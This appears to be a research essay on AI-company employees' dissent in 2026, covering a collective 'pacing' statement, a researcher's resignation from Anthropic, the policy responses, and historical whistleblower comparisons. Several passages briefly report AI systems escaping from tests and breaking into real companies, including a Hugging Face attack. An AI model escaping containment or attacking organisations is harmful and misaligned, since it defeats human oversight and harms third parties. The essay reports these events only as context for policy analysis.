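Most of the signatories were hardly going against their employers. They worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, and *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies had endorsed the statement by the end of launch day. People who signed before the endorsements may not have known they were coming, but their employers had already proposed similar ideas, and Altman later said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

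The senior signatories also offered protection to other employees who signed. The website lists the senior signatories first, beginning with the chief scientists of Thinking Machines and OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is seventh. A manager can hardly punish someone for signing the same text as the chief executive. Employees of Google and Meta had a little less protection, though Meta's chief scientist signed. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, pointed out in her comment that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had publicly supported having the ability to slow down.

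The share of staff who signed was highest where leaders backed the statement most strongly, as one would expect if fear of sanctions had been holding people back. But Anthropic also attracts people who worry about AI, and some employees may have signed because their chief executive did. The pressure to follow the chief executive can't have been very strong, since about nine in ten of Anthropic's staff did not sign.

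Some signatories still hid their names. A copy of the list saved on launch day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories, and many of the anonymous ones worked at Anthropic. The Anthropic employees had little reason to fear being fired for agreeing with their own chief executive. They may have worried about future employers, colleagues who disliked the idea, or abuse from strangers, or they may just have valued their privacy. In 2024, by contrast, all four current OpenAI employees who signed the right-to-warn letter did so anonymously.

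Some of the 70 comments on that list came closer to dissent. Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make a catastrophe more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned AI at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". All three used their real names. Only about 6 percent of the signatories left a comment, and most comments were milder.

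Some signatories mainly wanted to show people how many others agreed. John Schulman of Thinking Machines said that the statement "helps establish common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought people at different companies, and in both China and the United States, could coordinate once they saw that the others also wanted to slow down. But in the statement, signatories asked only for the option of slowing down, so signing it did not show that a person wanted to use that option.

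### Strong words or many signatures

Nate Soares, who had urged company researchers to speak more bluntly in 2025, reviewed the statement clause by clause. He was glad it existed and praised what it said about automated research, but called it "a far cry from real candor". He objected to the opening sentence, which says that AI could make the future dramatically better but that this is not guaranteed. He said experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or more than 90 percent, and that nobody would describe a bridge with those odds as a possible improvement to people's commutes. He also thought promising "security measures" made the problem sound more manageable than it is. He would have written that society may "need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

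Mowshowitz preferred Soares's version of that clause but defended the decision not to use it, because "saying 'stop' would have lost a lot of signatories". He thought the organisers were right to separate preparing for a slowdown from starting one, to write "pace" instead of "pause", and not to spell out the threat of extinction. These choices let people sign even if they doubted the stronger claims.

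The signatories' remarks support him. Vie McCoy of OpenAI was proud to have signed but wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think AI was yet advancing dangerously fast. Danny Sawyer of Google thought trying to control the pace could do more harm than good, and signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement". At least some of these people would probably have refused to sign Soares's version, though nobody knows how many others felt the same way.

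The mild wording made the signatures harder to interpret, because Carroll and Hadfield count equally towards the total. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic with a public warning in September, also signed. The comments partly solved this problem by letting people add stronger views without driving away the cautious. The organisers could also have offered a second, stronger sentence as an option. Comparing the two totals would have shown how many people agreed with Soares and were willing to say so.

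Leo Szilard had also softened his 1945 petition to win wider support among colleagues, but the 2026 text had to be acceptable to employers as well. Soares assumed that the companies' communications teams had fought over the wording. If so, the statement is better evidence of what the companies would tolerate than of what their employees believed.

### The suspicion of commercial motives

Some critics dismissed the statement as an attempt to protect profits. A coordinated slowdown could help the leading companies stay ahead, and warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also advertise it. The timing added to the suspicion. In July the Chinese model Kimi K3, which anyone could download, came close to the best American models. Less than a week before the statement appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as allies against such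 competitors.

OpenAI's position was less consistent than that suggests, since it also signed an industry letter defending open models. The pacing statement doesn't mention open models, and a slowdown would cost the leading companies money too. Employees who own equity share their employer's interest in its success, but that interest poorly explains why some of them called the race suicidal or asked for binding regulation.

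Commercial interest better explains the companies' endorsements of the statement, which committed neither company to slowing down. Anthropic's June proposal would have suspended development only if no competitor took advantage of the pause, a condition that The Star said was widely seen as nearly impossible to meet soon. Schulman wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved. Doing that would be a better test of their sincerity than endorsing the statement.

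### The response in Washington

The day after the statement came out, Altman told reporters at the Capitol that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), he wanted the government to control the tools for pacing it, but his main topic in those meetings was the capabilities of OpenAI's next model. The administration was also close to issuing a voluntary process for reviewing advanced AI systems. That process can't be credited to the statement, because the statement's text describes the monitoring of new models as already under way.

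Policy researchers responded to the statement more directly. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, assessed its argument in a report and found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but much more uncertainty about how far this would speed up AI and how dangerous it would be. It still supported some preparation. The Center for American Progress noted that the signatories had left the pacing mechanisms undefined.

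The break-in and the statement supported different policies, which makes their effects easier to separate. An AI system escaping from a test is a reason to give the government power to shut down dangerous systems, while the statement called for international tools to slow the whole field. Members of both parties in Congress proposed shutdown powers that summer. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes these proposals after recounting AI security incidents. There is no sign that the US government had begun the international effort by the end of August. In early September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), issued by the sponsors of three state laws, cited AI agents "hacking companies in the real world" and asked AI companies to agree on a framework for pacing.

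One reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that employees' letters work when they pressure the employees' own managers, but that this one was aimed at a government with little interest in sharing control of a military technology. Another, who sometimes talks to policymakers, said such letters are useful because politicians know they can't judge the technology themselves, and a credible public signal gives them "cover" to act.

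## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who had signed the pacing statement, resigned from Anthropic six weeks after the statement came out and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Senior safety researchers who stayed at Anthropic publicly confirmed much of what he said. Five days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

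### What Coxon said

*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints the seven messages Coxon posted on X on the evening of 8 September. Coxon wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone before the decade ends. He said many executives and senior researchers softened this for the press but told him privately that they were afraid.

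Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed no one else would act responsibly and so felt they had to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a private company should not launch. In the last message, he urged researchers at AI companies to call for different conditions instead of keeping their heads down.

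Coxon disclosed no secrets and accused nobody of a specific wrong. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race eventually has to cut corners. He had broken ranks but was not a whistleblower, so whistleblower laws such as California's SB 53 would have been little use to him.

### The equity and the start date

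Anthropic employees must stay six months before any of their equity vests. Coxon told Axios that he left after four months, too early to receive any. Other accounts give a shorter stay. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post, cites a Daily Caller report that he joined in July, which would make his stay ten weeks at most. In a reply quoted in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could reach "such a definitive conclusion after six weeks on the job".

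All of these figures are under six months, so he gave up the equity whichever is right. The dispute matters more for judging how much he could have learned about Anthropic. In his first message he wrote that he had spent "the last three years" at the two companies, without saying that nearly all of that time was at OpenAI.

Coxon kept his OpenAI equity, so he might have benefited from harm to Anthropic. But he also accused OpenAI, which could only reduce the value of that equity.

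The lost equity was a cost but not a sanction, because anyone who leaves Anthropic within six months loses it, whatever their reason. Daniel Kokotajlo, by contrast, risked equity he had already earned at OpenAI. Anthropic had promised in 2024 to drop non-disparagement terms from its severance agreements, which may be why Coxon could criticise the company on the day he left.

### The colleagues who backed him

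Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied soon afterwards that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, posted in a personal capacity. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". A third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

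According to paddo, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the moment called for "extreme caution", and two OpenAI safety staff wrote that the companies should slow down. Pachocki had already argued for voluntary steps to slow development and for binding rules in a blog post two days before the resignation, so Coxon did not prompt that position. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters it had started training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

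Zvi Mowshowitz called the replies a preference cascade, meaning that people revealed views they had been hiding. The term doesn't fit Hubinger very well, because he was already willing to speak. He had said in 2025 that it would be better if nobody were building AGI, and Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, notes that Hubinger had posted similar warnings for years. The resignation gave him a much larger audience. The term may fit Marks and Benton better, depending on what they had said publicly before.

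Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is true, it is evidence against the idea that AI companies are silent because frightened junior staff hide an alarm their bosses don't feel. Many junior employees may just be less worried, as Leo Gao had said of his colleagues at OpenAI. Coxon's claim was about senior people, who he said spoke more frankly in private than to the press. That is one person's report of conversations with unnamed people, though Marks and Hubinger made it more believable.

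### Where Amodei's agreement stopped

Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for AI companies to slow down. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". He also said in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. This was a harsher charge than Coxon's complaint about softened language.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued for slowing the rate at which models improve so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon had written that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". But he had also welcomed the prospect of pacing agreements between American companies, so the two men were closer on what to do inside the United States than the words "ban"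 and "pace" suggest.

They differed more on who should decide. Coxon objected to a private company making the gamble at all. Vonk (2026) points out in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that the essay committed Anthropic to only the first of its three steps, giving outside evaluators a desk, a badge and a laptop inside the company. The other two were requests to the rest of the industry. Anthropic would still set its own speed, with more people watching. paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That is a little unfair, since outsiders with that kind of access could see problems the company would rather not publicise, but the essay did not stop any training run.

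### The backlash

There are no reports that Anthropic punished Coxon or disciplined Hubinger, Marks or Benton. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether. If he does, nobody will learn whether another AI company would have refused to hire him. Five days later, ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) wrongly introduced him on national television as a former safety researcher.

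The three who replied had some protection. Amodei had signed the July statement and said the year before that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". Punishing staff for a similar estimate would have looked absurd and made headlines weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. But admitting the company had no plan was riskier than giving a probability. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing ahead of the share sale. The writer Cal Newport responded with an essay, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

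OpenAI was similarly tolerant of safety warnings from its leaders. Paul Christiano, who used to run alignment research there, joined its board the day after Coxon resigned. He warned that if superintelligence were built without better alignment, people would permanently lose control of it and most people could die.

The wider field treated Coxon more harshly. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, wrote in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026) that "many factions of AI" had used details of Coxon's account and personal life to make him a scapegoat. Lambert considered Coxon sincere and said that better-established researchers who knew him had defended him. The ridicule of Coxon is the closest thing in the case to an informal sanction, although some of it came from people outside AI research.

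Other critics objected to the publicity. The Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the first message appeared, and three AI-policy accounts had reposted it with comments within 15 minutes. Daniel Kokotajlo's interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan came out the same day. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, said the publicity appeared coordinated. Lambert agreed that Coxon had arranged the story with the newspaper and suspected he had asked advocacy groups to share it, but called this normal practice. The embargoed interview shows that Coxon wanted attention, which was already obvious from his messages, but it has no bearing on whether his account of the two companies was accurate. Colleagues who worked there confirmed his account.

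Fortune (2026) complained instead that such warnings leave the public anxious and "unsure what to do next". Coxon had addressed his request to researchers, so ordinary readers had little to act on.

Few researchers seem to have followed Coxon in resigning. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants. This was less than a month after Coxon resigned, but the timing is poor evidence that his resignation led to Robinson's.

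### Why this warning spread

Other researchers, including Jan Leike of OpenAI, had resigned with much the same message. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and planned to take a poetry degree.

| Post | Views | Time of count |
|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million | Total reported in September 2026 |
| Sharma, February 2026 | About 1 million | After 48 hours |
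| Coxon, September 2026 | 169 million | After five days |
| Hubinger's reply to Coxon | 41 million | After two days |

Coxon's post had about 28 times as many views as Leike's. X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, so the same person can be counted more than once.

paddo thinks the replies made the difference, because Anthropic's own alignment lead had turned one man's claim into something closer to a disclosure. The replies did set the case apart from Sharma's. But Hubinger's earlier warnings had not spread far, so his reply probably owed much of its audience to Coxon, as well as the other way round. Leike had also received some support from above in 2024, when Sam Altman agreed that OpenAI had more to do, and his post stayed near 6 million. Altman did not, however, say that AI might kill everyone.

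Lichtenberg points to public anger about data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 percent of respondents said that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent worried about electricity prices. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. But polls show opinion turning in February and March, when Sharma's resignation drew an audience of about a million, and Coxon's messages don't mention electricity, jobs or data centres. The anger may better explain why politicians responded so quickly than why people read the post.

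The break-in at Hugging Face is a better candidate for what changed between February and September. Newton reports that Anthropic's models had also escaped from tests and compromised at least three organisations. Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which had dried out by September. Readers who had heard about AI systems breaking into companies knew that part of the danger was already real.

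Chance could account for much of the rest. In a cascade, a small early advantage, such as a newspaper exclusive, can grow into an enormous one. The newsletter Obsolete argues that no fake campaign could get 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the AI industry would have a better image. That is a good argument against the response having been manufactured, but it doesn't rule out luck.

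Repost rates give a small clue to why Coxon's message reached more people than Sharma's. People reposted Sharma's about once for every 200 views and Coxon's about once for every 1,000. Since viewers were less likely to repost Coxon's message, its extra reach must have come more from news coverage, replies and X's recommendations. Repost rates may also fall as a post reaches people with less interest in the subject, so the lower rate doesn't mean that his first readers were less impressed.

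The break-ins probably drew the audience, and the replies gave journalists a reason to treat a junior researcher's opinion as news. Saying much more would require comparing an hourly record of views with the times of the interview and the replies.

### What changed in policy

By early December there had been a lot of political activity, but very little of it traces back to employees with any confidence.

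| Date in 2026 | Response | Credit due to employee dissent |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10 September | Senators comment on the warning | Strong, but these were only remarks |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress | Moderate for the July statement, weak for Coxon |
| 18 September | Customers bring an antitrust suit | Indirect, through the executives |
| 29 September | Companies sign a White House accord | Weak |
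| 4 October | Trump announces an AI task force | Weak |
| 30 November | Amodei proposes principles for a law | Weak to moderate |
| 3 December | White House announces audit deadlines | Weak |

**Congress.** Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, cited the warning in support of a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Sanders promised on 9 September to introduce the bill soon, while Newton says he and Representative Greg Casar had announced it earlier that month. Sanders was working on the bill before Coxon resigned. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the same week, but into the Hugging Face attack.

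Amodei's September essay came four days after the resignation, which is very little time to write it and arrange for outside evaluators to work inside the company. His stated reasons were the speed of recent progress and the Hugging Face attack. The employees' July statement is more likely to have influenced the essay, which adopted its language of pacing the frontier. But Anthropic had already proposed a way to coordinate a pause in June, and Amodei had signed the statement himself, so it is hard to tell who influenced whom. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that heads of other large AI companies then joined the call. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) names Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk among them.

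On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) adds that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks. Employees' only connection to the suit is that they may have helped persuade the executives to support a slowdown. The suit came from customers, so it isn't an in-group sanction, but it gives company lawyers a new reason to want executives to say less. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators.

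On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). On 29 September, he and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Arnold & Porter, 2026, *What's In A Name?*). On 4 October, he announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

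Several things could explain Trump's shift in those weeks. The chief executives were asking for action, AI systems had attacked real companies, and AI had become an issue in the November elections. Employees had added to the alarm, but in July they had asked for an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, whereas the accord was a voluntary arrangement with American companies. Trump had not become a supporter of strict rules. In November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

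**Amodei's November proposals.** Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, moved closer to Coxon on who should decide, by proposing that the government have the power to block risky training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five principles for a law:

1. Companies would have to assess risks.
2. Outsiders would test and audit their models.
3. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
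4. A speed limit would apply to using AI to improve AI.
5. The government could pace the frontier.

Amodei suggested a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day (Parekh, 2026), so investors evidently did not expect the delay to cost much. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September plan to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85. By contrast, Trump's adviser David Sacks attacked the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

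On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These measures carry out the September accord and look more like Amodei's evaluators than anything Coxon or the July signatories requested. Auditors have no promotions or friendships inside the company to lose, so they could report things an employee might hesitate to mention, though the companies will choose and pay the auditors.

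## Costs, allies and policy results compared

Jacob Coxon's warning brought him mainly ridicule, whereas Arthur Tamplin lost almost his whole staff and Timnit Gebru lost her job. The policy results varied just as much. In the table, a strong link means officials or managers named the dissenters as a reason for a decision, or did what they had asked with no other obvious cause. A moderate link means the dissent was one of several likely causes, and a weak link means little more than timing connects the dissent to the decision.

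| Case | Who spoke | Who imposed costs | Heaviest cost | Allies | Policy result | Link to the dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1944–46 | Project scientists, many of them junior | US Army | Investigation of Szilard; possibly lost clearances | Civic groups, unions and Senator McMahon, after the war | No change in the bomb's use; May-Johnson bill failed and a civilian commission followed | None before Hiroshima, fairly strong after it |
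| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–63 | Oppenheimer, a leading government adviser; Teller, who testified against him | Atomic Energy Commission; physicists, in Teller's case | Oppenheimer's clearance | Most Los Alamos scientists for Oppenheimer; Strauss for Teller | Hydrogen bomb went ahead; test ban treaty in 1963 | None for the 1949 advice, moderate for the treaty |
| Radiation limits, 1969–75 | Gofman and Tamplin, at a government-funded laboratory | Atomic Energy Commission and laboratory managers | Research staff and funding | Senator Muskie and state officials | National Academy review; tighter reactor limits | Strong for the review, moderate for the limits |
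| Recombinant DNA, 1973–76 | Leading biologists; critics who wanted stricter rules | Other biologists | Sinsheimer's committee invitations | National Academy; Cambridge city council, for the critics | NIH guidelines; stricter rules in Cambridge | Strong |
| Enhanced viruses and mirror life, 2011–26 | Epidemiologists and biologists, many of them senior | Nobody clearly | None clearly documented | Former biosecurity advisers; charities, for mirror life | Funding pause in 2014; ban on funding mirror organisms in 2026 | Moderate for the pause, strong for mirror life |
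| Google, 2018–21 | Thousands of staff; two team leaders | Google | Gebru's and Mitchell's jobs | Academics and nine members of Congress | Maven contract lapsed; internal inquiry; no law | Strong for both company decisions |
| OpenAI exit agreements, 2024 | Mostly former employees | OpenAI | Threat to about $2 million of equity, never carried out | Journalists, well-known academics and senators | OpenAI dropped the terms; California passed SB 53 | Strong for the terms, weak for SB 53 |
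| Speaking while employed, 2025–26 | Researchers speaking alone | Nobody clearly | None confirmed | Other safety researchers | None traced | None |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | More than 1,200 employees, including executives | Nobody known | None known | OpenAI, Anthropic and two nonprofits | Amodei's call for slower progress | Moderate |
| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | One researcher | AI researchers and commentators | Ridicule | Three Anthropic safety researchers; Senator Sanders | White House accord and audit deadlines | Weak |

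Employers and funders imposed nearly all the formal sanctions, while fellow scientists mostly shunned dissenters, ridiculed them or stopped inviting them. Dissenters who were punished more heavily did not achieve more. The Maven signatories ended a contract and apparently lost nothing, while Oppenheimer lost his clearance after giving advice that the president rejected. The last four cases also involve some of the same companies and people, so they are not fully independent evidence.

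### Whistleblowers in other fields

Ten cases are too few to show how common punishment is. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 cases picked at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Of the whistleblowers, 57 to 67 percent suffered retaliation and 43 to 57 percent suffered harm to their careers. Whistleblowing helped the careers of 17 to 30 percent.

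The ranges reflect missing information. Seventeen of the 30 definitely suffered retaliation, and the sources were unclear about three more. Even if the two lists were typical of all whistleblowers, the sample is so small that the true retaliation rate could easily be as low as 40 percent or as high as 80.

Beri and Baker also looked for what had discouraged these people from speaking. Fear of retaliation was a deterrent in at least 13 of the 30 cases (43 percent), the prospect of losing social standing in at least 14, and doubt that anyone would act on the report in at least 12. Informal sanctions therefore seem to have worried about as many of them as formal ones did. All 30 spoke anyway, so these figures don't show how many other people the same worries kept silent.

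AIWI, the whistleblower support group, has published a collection of cases more closely related to AI. It has six named cases, including Kokotajlo and Gebru, and 16 anonymous ones, all from technology companies. Three of the six named people founded organisations, and Shane Jones still works at Microsoft, whose image generator he criticised. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but is still out of work, according to AIWI.

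AIWI finds that all six named cases affected the company concerned, but it counts increased public scrutiny as an effect, and a case that attracted no scrutiny would probably not have made the list. It credits only two cases with influencing laws: Frances Haugen's disclosure of internal Facebook documents and Kokotajlo's refusal to sign. However, AIWI acknowledges elsewhere that the direct link between Kokotajlo's case and any law is unknown.

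The anonymous cases in AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* all date from the year to February 2026, and AIWI concludes that anonymous disclosures are now far more common than named ones. That comparison is shaky because AIWI chose its 22 cases from more than 70, and some of the 16 anonymous ones hardly count as anonymous dissent. One is about OpenAI's subpoenas, where Joshua Achiam and the heads of the nonprofits gave their names, and another relied partly on Pentagon officials. But the collection suggests that anonymity works better for someone with documents to leak than for someone who simply thinks the AI race is reckless. After an anonymous Meta employee exposed internal rules that let chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children, Meta revised the rules and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies.

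Studies of ordinary workplaces are much larger. *Clean as a whistle* (Brown, 2019) surveyed 17,778 people in 46 Australian and New Zealand organisations. Of those who had reported wrongdoing, 81.6 percent described at least one informal repercussion and 48.8 percent a formal one. The informal figure overstates punishment because it includes stress and disruption to the person's work. IBAC's summary of the same research, *Organisational culture key to whistleblower wellbeing*, reports that managers or colleagues treated people badly in 41 percent of cases, which is a more useful figure. The organisations that took part probably cared more than most about handling reports well, so the rate elsewhere may be higher.

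*The Global Business Ethics Survey* (Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 2023) covered 75,495 employees in 42 countries, and 46 percent of those who reported misconduct said they faced retaliation for it. In an American survey from 2011, the figure was 22 percent, according to the CFA Institute.

Researchers have found higher rates in fraud cases. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that 82 percent of employee whistleblowers lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed, but the figure is based on only 17 people. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, tracked as many as 1,168 people who had sued under the False Claims Act, which lets citizens sue companies that defraud the US government in return for part of the money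 recovered.

| Study | People studied | Share who suffered retaliation or bad treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck and colleagues | 17 employees in large fraud cases | 82% |
| Dey and colleagues | Employees who sued over fraud | 79% |
| Beri and Baker | 30 notable whistleblowers | 57–67% |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative | Employees in 42 countries who reported misconduct | 46% |
| IBAC | Australian and New Zealand employees who reported wrongdoing | 41% |
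| CFA Institute | American employees who reported wrongdoing, 2011 | 22% |

Retaliation rates are lower in ordinary workplaces than in famous cases or lawsuits, but the studies measured different things. The 79 percent figure also comes from allegations by plaintiffs, who had a reason to mention any retaliation.

Dey and colleagues found milder lasting effects. Up to ten years later, whistleblowers' incomes were about 7 to 9 percent below those of similar colleagues, or roughly $6,000 a year. These figures are rough because the researchers estimated income from the neighbourhoods where people lived. They found no clear increase in divorce or legal trouble. In a smaller group of 89 people with online career profiles, 52 percent moved to a job at least as good as the one they had left.

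### Who is missing from the famous cases

Suppose that 100 researchers at each of two companies think a new model is dangerous. One company tolerates criticism, and 60 of its researchers speak. The other makes it known that it fires critics, so only one speaks, and the company fires that person. A collection of famous dissenters might include people from both companies, but it would leave out the 99 who kept quiet at the second, who are the best evidence that the threat worked. If the threat had silenced all 100, there would be no punishment to record.

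Famous cases can make speaking out look more or less harmful to the speaker than it is. Dismissals are more newsworthy than polite meetings, so collections of cases probably include too many people who suffered. But people who expected the worst treatment may have stayed silent, which would overrepresent those with tenure, savings or another job offer. Nobody knows which bias is larger. Collections also leave out people who spoke and had no effect. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample includes only successful reports. They tried to record colleagues who had stayed silent, but found too little information to publish.

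The ten cases in the table have the same problem, so they can show that a sanction happened but not how often sanctions work. To measure that, researchers have to ask the people who said nothing, as the 2011 survey did. The Ethics Resource Center's *Inside the Mind of a Whistleblower* (2012) reports that 45 percent of American employees had seen misconduct in the past year, and 65 percent of those had reported it. According to the CFA Institute, 46 percent of those who didn't report it said they feared retaliation.

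Out of every 100 people who saw misconduct, 65 reported it, and about 14 of those said they were punished. The other 35 stayed silent, about 16 of them partly or wholly out of fear. By their own accounts, then, slightly more people stayed silent out of fear than were punished for reporting. A collection of whistleblowers would leave out all 16, because they never reported anything. But more than half of the silent group didn't mention fear, and some who did may have found it easier to admit than indifference.

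These surveys also covered misconduct, such as fraud or breaking safety rules. An AI researcher who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast may have no violation to report, so the rates may not apply.

### Does seniority protect the speaker?

Eminent scientists issued the warnings about recombinant DNA and mirror life, and there is little sign that colleagues punished them. Senior people also seem to fare better after speaking up in ordinary workplaces. Brown found that non-managers reported worse treatment than managers, and Dey and colleagues found that the income losses fell mainly on rank-and-file employees.

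Seniority helps protect critics from colleagues and junior managers, but it can give someone at the top a stronger reason to act against them. Oppenheimer was more senior than almost any other scientist in these cases, and he lost his clearance partly because the government listened to him. Gebru and Mitchell, who led a team, and Sinsheimer, who ran a division at Caltech, were also senior. At least a third of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample were executives, and most of the sample still suffered retaliation.

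A job that the people they criticise don't control seems to protect critics better than rank does. Gofman had his professorship and Oppenheimer had his post in Princeton, but the Google team leaders worked for the company they were criticising.

### Do numbers protect people but soften the message?

The first half of this claim has reasonable support. Google does not seem to have dismissed anyone for signing the Maven letter, and there are no reports of sanctions against the 2026 pacing signatories. But the Army drew up lists of the people who signed Szilard's petition, possibly for retaliation, and Google dismissed about 50 people over sit-ins in 2024. The sit-ins were more disruptive than a letter, so they differed from the Maven case in more than group size. The 2,695 colleagues who signed in support of Gebru did not get her job back, though none of them seems to have lost a job for signing.

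In Brown's survey, people who reported wrongdoing said managers treated them better when more people had reported it too. Accounts from managers and compliance staff of the cases they had dealt with showed no such effect, and the estimate was very slightly in the opposite direction. People who reported alongside others may have felt better treated because they were not alone.

Large groups sometimes write forceful letters. The Maven employees asked Google never to build warfare technology, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* called the language of "We Will Not Be Divided" unusually blunt. Both letters asked an employer to refuse particular military work, so people with different views about AI in general could sign. The pacing organisers needed people with very different views to agree about the future of the whole industry. They also had to persuade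 a wary government, which Nolan suggests may be why the wording was careful. Having many signatories seems to soften a letter mainly when they disagree about how far to go.

### Do sanctions fall hardest on those who go further?

The recombinant DNA debate fits this claim best. The biologists who proposed a limited pause kept their influence, while Sinsheimer, who wanted stricter rules, stopped getting committee invitations. Tamplin's case also fits, because managers edited his call for a halt to new reactors and later took away his staff.

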